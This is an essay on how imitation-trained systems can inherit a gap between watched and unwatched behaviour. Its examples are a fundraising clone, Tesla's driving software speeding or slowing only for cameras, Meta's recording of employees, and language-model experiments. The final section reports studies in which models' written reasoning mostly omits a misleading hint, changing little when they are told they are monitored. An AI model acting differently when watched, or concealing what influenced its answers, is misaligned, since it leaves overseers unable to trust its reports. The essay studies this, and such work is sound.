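In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version with feedback that was sometimes wrong. In some settings, the clone repeated its first random choice indefinitely and did no better than chance, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. A small change to the settings could determine whether the clone succeeded or failed.

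More recordings do not solve the problem, because they show how an employee who knew about the checks continued after entering a false pledge, but not what that employee would have done after a false pledge entered by someone who didn't know. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training, then asking the expert what they would have done at that point. Swamy and colleagues proved that methods which let the learner act during training can eventually match the demonstrator, provided that the learner's observations gradually reveal the hidden fact and it can recover from early mistakes.

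Asking the fundraisers such questions would give the company monitored answers about unmonitored conduct, because an employee who is asked "Would you enter a false pledge here?" knows that someone will read the answer. De Haan and colleagues also suggest questioning the expert to resolve causal confusion, and the same objection applies.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, tried to learn from recordings alone. They distinguish facts that only the demonstrator knows from disturbances that neither the demonstrator nor the learner can see. The fundraisers' expectations are an example of the first. Donors who later deny a genuine pledge are something like the second, since they make honest employees look dishonest in the company's records. The method can remove the effect of such disturbances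 if they fade over time and simply add to the demonstrator's intended action. But where the demonstrator knew more than the learner, the method can still aim only for an average based on whatever the history reveals.

Language models do something similar with ordinary mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models kept a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, largely avoided the effect.

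In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a more persistent version. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, showing a model failed attempts at a problem reduced its performance by 10–20%, and its new errors resembled the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checking fully removed the effect. The results show that current systems can continue a pattern of failure because it is already in their history. Since the errors were in arithmetic and reasoning, they do not show that a model would drift into dishonesty.

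### Collecting more informative records

The company could avoid some of these problems by labelling each recording to show whether the employee expected a check. The label must reflect the employee's expectation, not the company's audit rate. At Site D, a clone trained with labels based on the real rate would have learned that cheating is most common when checking is most frequent. Asking employees what they expect might make them more careful, so the company would be safer recording what it told them and which reports they received.

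Developers already use such labels for other purposes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each document's web address to a language model's training text. This sped up training and let users steer the model by giving it a suitable address. Towards the end of training, the researchers removed the addresses so that the model would also work without them. If a company removed the labels from the fundraisers' recordings in the same way, the averaging problem would return, because the clone would again train on both kinds of week without labels.

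A clone that relies on labels may also perform badly without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, on artificial text, models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source of a short unlabelled passage. The company should therefore supply the label in deployment too.

Labels are of little use unless some of the recordings show unmonitored conduct. These could come from covert recording, if the law and the employees' agreement allow it, or from a system that has run so long that people no longer react to it, which was probably true of the hospital dispensers. If employees can switch the recording off, it may miss the times when they cheat. The dataset need not be large. If pledges were independent of one another, about 600 from each kind of week would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 5%.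 That is about five weeks' work for one busy fundraiser, but the company would need recordings of many employees to find out whether a few of them did most of the cheating.

Training on unchecked weeks teaches the clone how employees cheat. A company could instead keep those recordings out of training and use them only to measure the employees' gap. The training data would then not determine how the clone behaves in unchecked weeks, just as when the clone was trained only on checked weeks, so the company would have to measure that behaviour separately.

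The cue should also vary independently of everything else in the recordings. Ideally, the company would randomly choose the weeks in which employees expect to be checked, at every call centre and for every charity. If it can no longer do this, it could rebalance the recordings it has. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that learned two ways of pulling a book from a shelf. Each usually appeared in the demonstrations with a different background colour, so the robot could choose its movement by the colour. The researchers identified the demonstrations that caused failures and adjusted the training set, after which the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

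Randomly assigned checks would also give the company a fair test of the finished clone. The company could give the clone the same calls twice, once with the banner and once without, and compare the rates of false pledges. It should repeat this over many complete runs, including some whose history already contains a false pledge, because a clone whose false-pledge rate is 3.5% on its first pledge may have a different rate by its hundredth.

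## Tesla's driving software and the habits of human drivers

Most driving takes place with no police officer or speed camera in sight, so recordings of it mostly show unmonitored conduct. They include small offences that many drivers commit every day, such as going a little over the limit or rolling slowly past a stop sign. Tesla used such recordings to train Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches and stays ready to take over. The recordings may have contained too little restraint to begin with, which is a different concern from the worry that an agent trained on closely supervised office work will not keep its restraint.

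### From written rules to customers' driving

Tesla's engineers originally wrote the rules for driving the car by hand, in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Isaacson's *Cars that learn from humans* (2023), part of a biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, describes how this changed. In 2022 the engineer Dhaval Shroff was working on a neural network that chose the car's path based on examples of what people had done in similar situations. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars.

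Shroff's team used only recordings in which people had handled a situation well, so he did not expect the network to drive like an average person. Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, marked the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Uber drivers work under observation, since passengers can rate every trip. Musk was in effect asking the graders to find unmonitored driving that looked as if a passenger were rating it. But passengers mostly care about comfort, courtesy and arriving on time, and few would deduct a star for driving at 35 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. So his standard favours smooth and considerate driving more clearly than it favours legal driving.

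Some rule-breaking is useful. Shroff showed Musk a road littered with bins and fallen traffic cones, where the network steered around the obstacles by crossing lane lines. People know when to do this, and it is hard to write a rule that covers every case. But the recordings the network learns from also show people breaking rules just to save time.

According to InsideEVs, Musk said while demonstrating version 12 that the software had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign or slowing for a speed bump. It did both because the drivers in its training videos had done so. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla moved city driving to a single neural network during 2024 and motorway driving at the end of September that year.

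Tesla's software no longer learns only from customers' driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, reports that trained operators have manually driven about 2 million miles in Europe to produce training data. These operators know that Tesla is recording them and wants good driving, so their driving is monitored conduct. If nothing in the video distinguishes operators from customers, a behavioural clone would learn a blend of how the two groups drive, much like the clone trained on unlabelled weeks at the call centre.

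### Stop signs

A car that rolls through a stop sign may have learned to do so from human drivers, or engineers may have programmed it to. In early 2022, after discussions with the safety regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States to remove a feature that let them roll through some junctions where every road has a stop sign. Engineers had programmed this feature, setting a top speed of 5.6 miles per hour and conditions such as no pedestrians or moving cars nearby. Tesla could switch it off with a software update.

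A learned habit has no such switch, so to remove it developers have to change the examples the network learns from or add a rule that overrides the network. It was also less clear that the regulator would object to a learned habit, because Teslarati reported in 2023 that the regulator was studying whether self-driving cars could creep through stop signs as people do. The recall is therefore better evidence that the regulator wanted full stops than Teslarati's report is.

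Musk seems to have preferred less caution. Isaacson writes that during a 25-minute test drive in April 2023, Musk never touched the wheel and intervened only a couple of times, by tapping the accelerator. He did this at a four-way stop, where he thought the car yielded too much. If developers treat such taps as corrections, the car will learn to wait less.

Stop signs were still a weak point in Tesla's 2025 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. The safety driver took over in 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (7%), the second-highest failure rate among 24 kinds of situation, although Tesla classed none of the failures as critical to safety. The totals do not show whether the car had rolled, braked late or waited too long.

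### Where imitation conflicts with European rules

The United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems, known as R171, sets out what such a system may do and when. Tesla told European regulators that FSD's network imitates high-quality, safe human driving and that a system of this kind does not fit rules written for predictable, rule-based software. It asked for five exemptions:

- on motorways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself and need not ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided that a camera can watch them;
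- the same applies on other roads;
- FSD may start a manoeuvre even if the driver seems distracted or has just had a warning;
- FSD may corner harder than R171 allows;
- FSD may sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to suit the surrounding traffic.

The last of these would allow the car to do what many human drivers do. To support it, Tesla took 708 random samples of its European test driving. In every sample, the software had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. In the 680 samples that remained after Tesla left out slow traffic, the car went faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it only 12 times, and it never went faster than the fastest of them.

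Tesla presents this as a way to correct for wrongly detected limits. If the software detects a limit of 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 70, keeping up with traffic is sensible. But if the detected limit is right, keeping up with faster traffic means speeding. Comparing FSD's speed with that of nearby cars cannot distinguish the two cases. It also cannot show how fast FSD drives on an empty street, because every sample included another vehicle.

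### A test in Brussels

In July 2026, testers from Johanna.be, a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a new Tesla Model 3 about 400 km over three days. They concentrated on streets with low speed limits. The table combines the main results from Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) with details from Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*.

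| Type of street | Places tested | Places where FSD exceeded the limit | Average top speed in those places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h |
| Residential zones with a 20 km/h limit | 12 | 5 (42%) | 26 km/h |

The figure of 44 km/h is the average of the highest speeds the car reached on the 16 stretches where it exceeded the limit, so its average speed across all the 30 km/h zones was lower. The testers drove some stretches more than once, making 59 passes in total. If one fast pass was enough to count a stretch among the 16, the car may have been speeding on fewer than 55% of the passes.

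The group also tested FSD on six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. FSD repeatedly tried to overtake them. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that on one drive it tried to pass the same cyclist four times, and the supervising driver aborted every attempt. The car was cautious around pedestrians, and usually around cyclists too. It often gave way early, and it also slowed for a cat.

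A group that campaigns for slower traffic ran this small test, using one car in dry weather. The group deliberately chose low-speed streets, so its percentages do not show how often FSD speeds in general, but its videos do show the speeding and the overtaking attempts.

Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked about the findings (*Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds*, 2026). Earlier in September, Tesla had published its own study, saying that FSD does not speed excessively in Europe and matches the surrounding traffic. The study covered more than 100 million km in five countries, according to Auto.cz, and Tesla reported that cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas.

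Tesla acknowledges that the similar comparisons it gave to regulators do not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, any of which may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. Even if the collision figures are right, they do not show whether the car speeds, because a car that often breaks the limit could still avoid many crashes by tracking other road users carefully.

### The delayed European vote

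The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* that Flanders followed in June, after Tesla completed 5,000 km of supervised testing there. Johanna.be sent its results to both authorities on 7 September and asked them to reconsider before a vote on EU-wide approval, then planned for 6 October.

That vote had still not taken place at the start of December. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a meeting due to consider FSD was moved to 15 December. *Q&A* (2026), from the road-safety organisation the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), says a vote is possible at that meeting and notes that Tesla now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asks governments to reject two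 functions that let the car exceed the speed limit.

Officials in Denmark and Estonia, which have approved FSD, told reporters that the driver remains responsible, including for speed, according to Claims Journal (2026). The threat of a fine can therefore still discourage speeding, but only by influencing the driver, since fines don't affect the software. For this to work, the driver has to know the speed limit, and in Brussels the car's screen usually displayed the wrong one.

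### Why the car exceeded the limit

The simplest explanation for the Brussels results is that FSD was working with the wrong speed limit, rather than imitating drivers who speed. It displayed an incorrect limit, often 50 km/h, on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. In many cases the screen had briefly shown the 30 km/h sign before switching to the higher number. In a comparison, a Citroën C3 identified all seven limits while the Tesla got six wrong, so the signs were readable.

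A top speed of 44 km/h is unremarkable for a car following a 50 km/h limit. FSD has had similar trouble in Australia, where a researcher who used it on the roads for 100 days found that it struggled with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

A wrong limit does not fully explain the car's speed, though. The car displayed the wrong limit on about 26 of the 29 stretches (90 per cent) but sped on only 16, so on at least ten or so it displayed the wrong limit and still stayed within 30 km/h. Traffic may have slowed it, or the network may have learned how fast people usually drive on similar-looking streets and driven more slowly than the displayed limit allowed.

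Two speed settings are another possible cause, but they can't account for the Brussels testers' results. The testers set *Speed Offset* to zero and switched off *Contextual Max Speed*. According to Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the first raises the car's maximum speed by a fixed percentage above the detected limit, and the second lets the software adjust the maximum based on what its cameras detect.

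Settings matter more in North America. US drivers can choose among modes such as Sloth, Chill, Hurry and Mad Max, and the car may exceed the speed limit. Version 14 introduced these modes to replace the percentage that drivers used to set themselves. In Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* (2026), a driver describes being caught at up to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone less than two minutes after switching FSD on in Standard mode. If Tesla designs a mode to exceed the limit, the resulting speeding is the company's decision, whatever the network learned from people.

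Training and development beyond imitation could also have contributed. Isaacson reports that Musk made miles between human interventions the project's main measure of success. Engineers looked for recurring interventions and changed the software to prevent them. A supervising driver who is comfortable at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone will not intervene, but may well press the accelerator if the car holds up the traffic behind. Software improved in this way would move towards whatever its supervisors tolerate, even if every original demonstration had been legal.

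Imitation is a better explanation for the attempts to overtake cyclists. Passing a cyclist is legal and normal on most roads, so the recordings must contain many examples. If the network does not distinguish cycle streets from other streets, it will probably overtake on both. The recorded drivers need not have done anything wrong, because the car would be copying lawful driving in a place where the law is different.

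The car's courtesy around pedestrians also fits this explanation. People have strong reasons not to hit anyone, so recordings should often show them driving carefully even when no police are nearby. Similarly, hospital staff cleaned their hands more often around patients in isolation, even when they knew of no auditor present.

Testers could separate these explanations by driving the same streets again with the correct limit supplied to the software. If the car then kept to 30 km/h, the wrong limit was the main cause. If it still drove as fast as local drivers usually do, a learned habit or a preference for fewer interventions would be more likely. Only Tesla could then compare versions of the network from before and after any training beyond imitation, which could help to separate those two.

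### Braking for speed cameras

FSD might learn a gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct from how people drive near speed cameras. Drivers commonly brake as they approach a fixed camera and speed up again once they have passed it, which traffic researchers call the *kangaroo effect*. The camera or a warning sign is often visible in the video, so a network trained on that video can learn the gap, just as the fundraising clone learned to respond to a banner. Copying ordinary speeding would not create such a gap, because it is much the same from one unwatched street to the next.

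Such a network would brake for speed cameras even if it had no representation of fines or police, and even though a speeding ticket goes to the person in the driver's seat.

Many drivers slow down before they can see a camera, because they know the road or a phone app has warned them. The video contains no sign of that knowledge, so the network would be trained on some braking that has no visible cause, which could weaken any link it learns between cameras and braking. A firm, correctly set speed cap would also reduce braking for cameras, since a car that cannot exceed the limit has little need to slow down for one. With a cap of 50 in a 30 km/h zone, however, the car could still drive faster where no camera was in sight.

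If FSD did learn the habit of slowing down for speed cameras, official speed checks would understate how fast it usually drives. A fixed camera would measure cars that had just slowed down for it, just as a visible hospital auditor counts hand cleaning that the audit has caused. A regulator would need the car's own speed records for the whole road.

Tesla's fixed-route tests covered tram lanes, school zones, bridges and roads on top of dikes, but Tesla did not list speed cameras among the situations tested. The pass rates therefore do not show whether FSD brakes for cameras. Testers could find out by driving one stretch of road repeatedly with its camera sometimes in view and sometimes covered, keeping the speed limit and settings the same. They could also put up a metal box of the same size to check whether the car slows for any unfamiliar object. Tesla could test this without further driving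 by editing the camera out of recorded video and comparing the speeds the network chooses.

### Grading the demonstrations

Tesla tries to filter out bad habits by grading its recordings of drivers and training only on the good ones. This can work, but when most people share a bad habit, the grading has to be very strict. Suppose that 80 of every 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and 20 stop fully. If the graders reject half of the rolling stops, 40 remain with the 20 full stops, and a clone trained on them will still roll through two-thirds of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the graders would have to reject nearly 99% of the rolling stops.

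Graders are unlikely to be strict about driving that looks normal to them. On video, a careful driver who rolls past a stop sign at walking pace can look much like one who stops, and the graders probably do the same themselves. A grader looking for a five-star Uber driver may even prefer the rolling stop because it is smoother.

Tesla's fixed-route tests may have the same weakness, because a test counts as a pass unless the safety driver takes over. By this measure, FSD passed 196 of 199 tests in *living streets*, low-speed streets where pedestrians have priority. In Brussels, it exceeded the speed limit in 5 of the 12 residential zones that Johanna.be tested. The cities and software versions differed, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a test would still count as a pass if the safety driver thought 26 km/h was reasonable in a 20 km/h zone and did not take over.

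Speed is easier to grade than a stop, since a computer can compare the recorded speed with the limit and reject every recording that exceeds it. Again, this works only if the computer has the right limit. If it used the same faulty limits that appeared on the screen in Brussels, it would accept a recording of someone driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone as well within the limit.

Braking for speed cameras is harder to catch by eye because each recording can look fine on its own. On roads with a 50 km/h limit, one recording might show a driver slowing smoothly to 48 km/h near a camera, and another might show a driver keeping up with traffic at 54 km/h with no camera nearby. A grader might pass both, and the gap appears only when someone compares many recordings made near speed cameras with many made away from them.

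A strict speed filter would remove this gap from the data but also change which roads the data came from. Suppose a camera is visible in 10% of recordings, and that 90% of drivers obey the limit near a camera while 30% obey it elsewhere. After the filter, cameras would appear in 25% of the remaining recordings. The network would still train on legal driving both with and without a camera, which is what matters here, but on fewer examples from roads where hardly anyone obeys the limit.

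The filter would also reject 64% of the recordings in this example. Isaacson reports that Tesla's network did not work well until it had learned from at least a million video clips. With almost two million cars on the road in 2023, Tesla could probably be that selective about speed and still have enough clips, but a smaller company might not.

Applying some other rules this strictly would be a mistake. A filter that rejected every recording of a car crossing a solid line would also reject those in which the driver was steering around fallen cones. Human graders are useful for deciding when breaking a rule was sensible, largely because they have a sense of what looks normal.

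## Meta's recording of its employees' computer use

Meta's employees worked with a recording icon on their screens, so the recordings may contain too little of what people do when they think nobody is watching. Most of Tesla's recordings, by contrast, show unmonitored driving.

### From announcement to suspension

Meta called its recording programme the Model Capability Initiative. When the company announced it in April 2026, its models could already write code but struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The software ran only in approved work applications and websites. Meta told employees in a memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work", BusinessWorld reported.

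Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that they could not opt out of the recording on a company laptop. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the exception was Europe, where privacy and labour law prevented Meta from using the software. A spokesperson promised that Meta would use the recordings only to train models and not to assess performance. On 30 April Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that no human was looking at what they did on their computers, according to leaked audio that Common Dreams (2026) quotes.

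Many employees objected. They nicknamed the recording icon the "Eye of Sauron", after the all-seeing enemy in *The Lord of the Rings*, and more than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition against the programme, NDTV reports. In their *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* (2026), employees alleged that Meta had let executives opt out. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo described in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026).

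Meta suspended the programme on 22 June after an employee filed a security report saying that sensitive data was exposed, according to Quartz (2026). Anyone inside the company could have opened 45,000 database tables, which included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Bosworth later explained that a researcher had put a processed copy of the data in the wrong place.

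The programme was still suspended in September. Meta has said that participation would be optional if the programme returned, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026). No outlet appears to have reported a restart since then.

### Whether the data trained a model

A Meta manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, but Bosworth told a staff meeting the same month that the data had been more useful than expected, according to NDTV. Both could be right if Meta used the data to train an experimental model or kept it for a later one.

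Meta's public disclosures do not establish whether it used the recordings for training. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark covers data collected up to June. The summary does not mention employee recordings, and Meta answered "No" when asked whether it had used any sources outside the listed categories. But the summary also describes the data as "curated and enriched" by Meta personnel, which probably refers to labelling and editing, though the wording is vague. *Muse Spark* (2026), by AIAL, which evaluates such summaries, scored this one at 48% for usefulness. At the end of October, Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) still found the accounts contradictory and took no side.

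No published study has measured the gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct in this data. Nobody outside Meta can compare an agent trained on the recordings with the employees who were recorded, so any estimate has to rely on how Meta collected the data and on how observation affects behaviour in other workplaces.

### What the recordings contain

If an employee processed expense claims in an approved application, the logged clicks and occasional snapshots could show that they opened a receipt, how long it stayed open and what they clicked next, but not whether they read it. The recording would also miss anything the employee did on a phone, in a meeting or in an application Meta had not approved.

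Some employees may have moved part of their activity out of view because of the recording. Gmail was an approved application, and Bosworth advised anyone with concerns not to check personal email on a work computer. Recordings of employees who took this advice would make their working days look more focused than they were, although an agent would lose nothing useful without examples of people reading personal email.

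The snapshots may also have captured the recording icon. If so, it would appear in all of them, like a banner in every recording of the fundraisers. An agent trained on those snapshots would probably work on screens without the icon, and the recordings would not determine how it responded to the icon's absence. Meta could prevent this by painting over the icon before training, but the employees would still have seen it while they worked.

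How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. People probably choose from a dropdown menu much the same way whether or not software records them, just as German hospital staff used almost the same amount of sanitiser per cleaning with and without an observer. But Bosworth wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them. Such an agent also has to learn when to open a receipt or question a figure, and people are more likely to skip those steps when they feel unobserved.

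### How recording may have changed the work

The icon reminded employees that the software was running, which may have affected their behaviour, since hospital staff reacted most strongly to auditors they could see. However, employees could easily have stopped noticing the icon because it was always on the screen, whereas auditors are present only some of the time.

Who was recording probably mattered more. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told Reuters that companies have historically used this kind of software to look for misconduct. The doctor who sat in on consultations in Tanzania had no power over the clinicians, whereas Meta could dismiss its employees. The week it announced the recording, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Employees who doubted the promise about performance reviews had a strong reason to look busy.

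Fear of the layoffs could also have made people work harder when the software was not running, because a manager can judge finished work without a recording. In that case, the recordings from April and May would show unusually diligent work even if the gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct was small, and a developer could easily mistake this for how employees normally worked.

Other features of the recording should have narrowed the gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct. It lasted about two months, and the effect of an observer can fade much sooner, as it did in Tanzania. Employees who believed what Zuckerberg said had little to gain by performing for the software. There was also so much data that a manager was unlikely to read much of it, although another program could search it for idle employees.

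It is hard to know how many people believed the promise. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used AI and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs, as Mion (2026) reports in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*. Meta says that people make its workforce decisions, according to Tilo (2026) in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. The lawsuit came after the recording had stopped, so it cannot have affected the data, but it and the leak would make the same promise harder to believe if Meta resumed the programme.

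Resentment could have led some employees to do less, an example of the "hidden costs of control". Bosworth said morale was probably among the worst in the company's history. The recordings probably capture routine clicking accurately and understate personal activity. They may also overstate how carefully people checked their work, but this is much less certain.

Freelancers who produce training data may work under closer observation. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI, a data company 49% owned by Meta, over its platform Outlier. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026), noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of the whole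 session.

Outlier also offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, one of the researchers said. Even someone working all 24 hours would have only about seven minutes per task. Constant observation may keep these freelancers at their desks, but the bonus encourages them to rush, and a model trained on their work could learn to rush too.

### What a pause button removes

A pause button protects privacy, but it also lets employees choose what the agent will learn from. Suppose an employee spends 48 minutes of a 480-minute day, or 10%, on slack such as shopping online. The employee pauses the recording for 30 minutes, which hides 24 minutes of slack and 6 minutes of work. Slack then makes up 24 of the 450 recorded minutes, or 5.3%.

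Recording more days like this one does not help:

| Days recorded | Minutes recorded | Slack recorded | Recorded share | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 24 | 5.3% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 45,000 | 2,400 | 5.3% | 0.11 points |
| 10,000 | 4,500,000 | 240,000 | 5.3% | 0.011 points |

The errors in the last column are calculated as if each minute were independent, so they are smaller than they would be in practice. More data reduces random error but leaves the recorded share 4.7 points too low, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong number.

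In general, if *s* is the true share of slack, and the software records a fraction *r* of slack minutes and a fraction *w* of working minutes, then

recorded share = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *w*)

In the example, *s* is 10%, *r* is 50% and *w* is 98.6%. The formula does not depend on the number of days. The recorded share is correct only if *r* equals *w*, which would happen if people pressed pause at random.

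Logging the length of each pause would help. A developer who knew that 30 minutes were missing could work out that the true share of slack lay between 5% (24 of 480 minutes), if the employee worked through the pause, and 11.3% (54 of 480), if the whole pause was slack. More days of recording would not narrow this range. The developer would have to find out what people do during pauses, and employees who paused the recording for privacy are unlikely to welcome the question.

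At Meta, the pause button probably affected only part of the data, since reports of it date from early June and the programme stopped on 22 June. If the employee in the example had worked six weeks without the button and three with it, the recordings would show 8.5% slack overall. Meta could have compared each employee's recordings from before and after the button was introduced. A sudden drop in recorded slack would suggest how much employees were hiding by pausing, though there would be no change for people who had already switched to their phones.

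Bosworth gave a different account in an interview covered by The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said that Meta expanded its opt-outs a couple of weeks after launch, and he described an "infinite pause". With no time limit on pausing, the employee could hide all 48 minutes, and the recordings would show no slack.

He also said that Meta had been collecting too much of the same thing, and that variety matters far more than volume when training a model. That is a good reason to collect fewer recordings, but letting employees pause recording is a poor way to get variety. People pause for unusual or sensitive tasks, so the remaining recordings will be more alike.

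Some of the unrecorded work may have been especially careful. An employee might pause the recording before opening a colleague's medical documents and then handle them with great discretion, leaving the agent with fewer examples of how to treat such documents. Few people would pause it before approving an expense claim unread, because they seldom plan to be careless. The recording is therefore more likely to omit planned slacking than carelessness, and carelessness is the bigger concern for the expense agent.

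When an employee is exempted, all of their activity is missing from the data. Suppose 20 of 100 employees spend 30% of their time slacking and the other 80 spend 5%, for an average of 10%. If half of the first group obtain exemptions, the average among those still recorded falls to 7.8%. The people who asked for exemptions at Meta may have been at least as diligent as their colleagues, but no one can tell from the recordings.

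### Finished work from before the recording

Developers can avoid the effects of recording by using work that people finished before anyone planned to train on it, because being recorded for training could not have influenced how they did it. In January 2026 OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload real work from previous jobs, such as presentations and spreadsheets, after removing confidential material, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*.

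Whoever produced the work did expect a manager or client to see it, though, and contractors who choose their own samples will probably leave out their worst ones. A more serious limitation is that finished work doesn't show the conduct that produced it. One analyst might check every figure in a quarterly report while another copies most of them from the previous quarter. If the figures happen not to have changed, the two reports are identical. A model trained on them learns what a good report looks like but not whether to check the figures. The Indonesian road accounts had the same limitation, since a tidy ledger did not show how much rock was in the road.

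Recordings of Meta's employees could show someone opening the source documents, but that person may have opened them because of the icon. The icon didn't influence the old spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet doesn't show whether anyone opened the documents.

Finished work could still help measure the recording's effect. Meta recorded staff in the United States but not in Europe, and the layoffs affected both. The company could compare the quality of similar work in the two regions before and after April 2026, for example by counting the errors that reviewers found in code. If errors fell more in the United States, the recording would be a plausible cause. Meta could make this comparison without opening the recordings, so it would not break its promise to use them only for training models. The comparison would miss any change in conduct that left the finished work the same, such as opening a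 receipt that turned out to be correct.

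## Experiments that tell language models whether they are watched

Researchers outside Meta cannot test an agent trained on its employees' recordings, but they can tell a public language model that someone is watching and measure whether its behaviour changes. A language model also begins as an imitation, because developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human text. This amounts to behavioural cloning with writers as the demonstrators. The text describes how people act both in front of inspectors and when unobserved, so a sentence such as "an auditor will review your work" can act as a monitoring cue.

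A language model therefore resembles the fundraising clone whose recordings included a banner. One difference is that people who write about what they did alone usually write for readers, so even the accounts of unwatched conduct in the training text may be franker or more flattering than the conduct was.

### Word choice in debates

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI has consciousness. Each group received one of five notices about observation, with 20 debates per notice. They mainly measured word variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and how much it rose between the first round and the last.

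| What the notice said | Rise in word variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| The same, without naming the observers | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

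For word variety, only the first and last notices differed significantly. The difference between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring could have been due to chance. So could the difference between human observers and the AI auditor, although Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that human evaluation has the stronger effect. Messages for an audience were significantly longer than the rest, but only by about 3%.

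These are measures of style. The agents made much the same arguments under every notice, with no change in emotional tone, but monitored agents used more numbered lists and headings. The experiment could not have detected shirking, because a debate gives an agent no work to skip and nothing to gain by cheating.

### Mentioning a misleading hint

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) came closer to measuring honesty. Mehta gave eleven models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a tag marking option B as verified, then checked whether each model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

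With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned it in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%). In another 1,911 trials, the instructions also said that researchers were monitoring and logging the models' reasoning, and asked the models to make sure it was accurate. The rate in those trials was 21.8%, and a difference of this size would often arise by chance.

Individual models varied around this average. The rate rose from 7% to 15% for Claude Opus 4 and from 3.3% to 9.6% for GLM-4.7, but fell for several others. The experiment compared eleven models, most with about 200 trials per condition, so one or two differences of this size are weak evidence that particular models respond to monitoring.

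Stronger warnings made little further difference. Mehta compared five wordings in a further 1,100 trials. Telling models that a safety researcher would review their reasoning produced a slightly lower rate than the basic notice (30.5% against 33.2%). The rate rose to 39.5% with a notice that combined every warning and incentive, but with about 220 trials per wording, that increase could also be due to chance.

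The models did respond when Mehta directly told them to report any hints, and they mentioned one in every trial of the main experiment. But in a separate test they also reported hints in 68% of questions that had none, so the instruction made them report hints indiscriminately.

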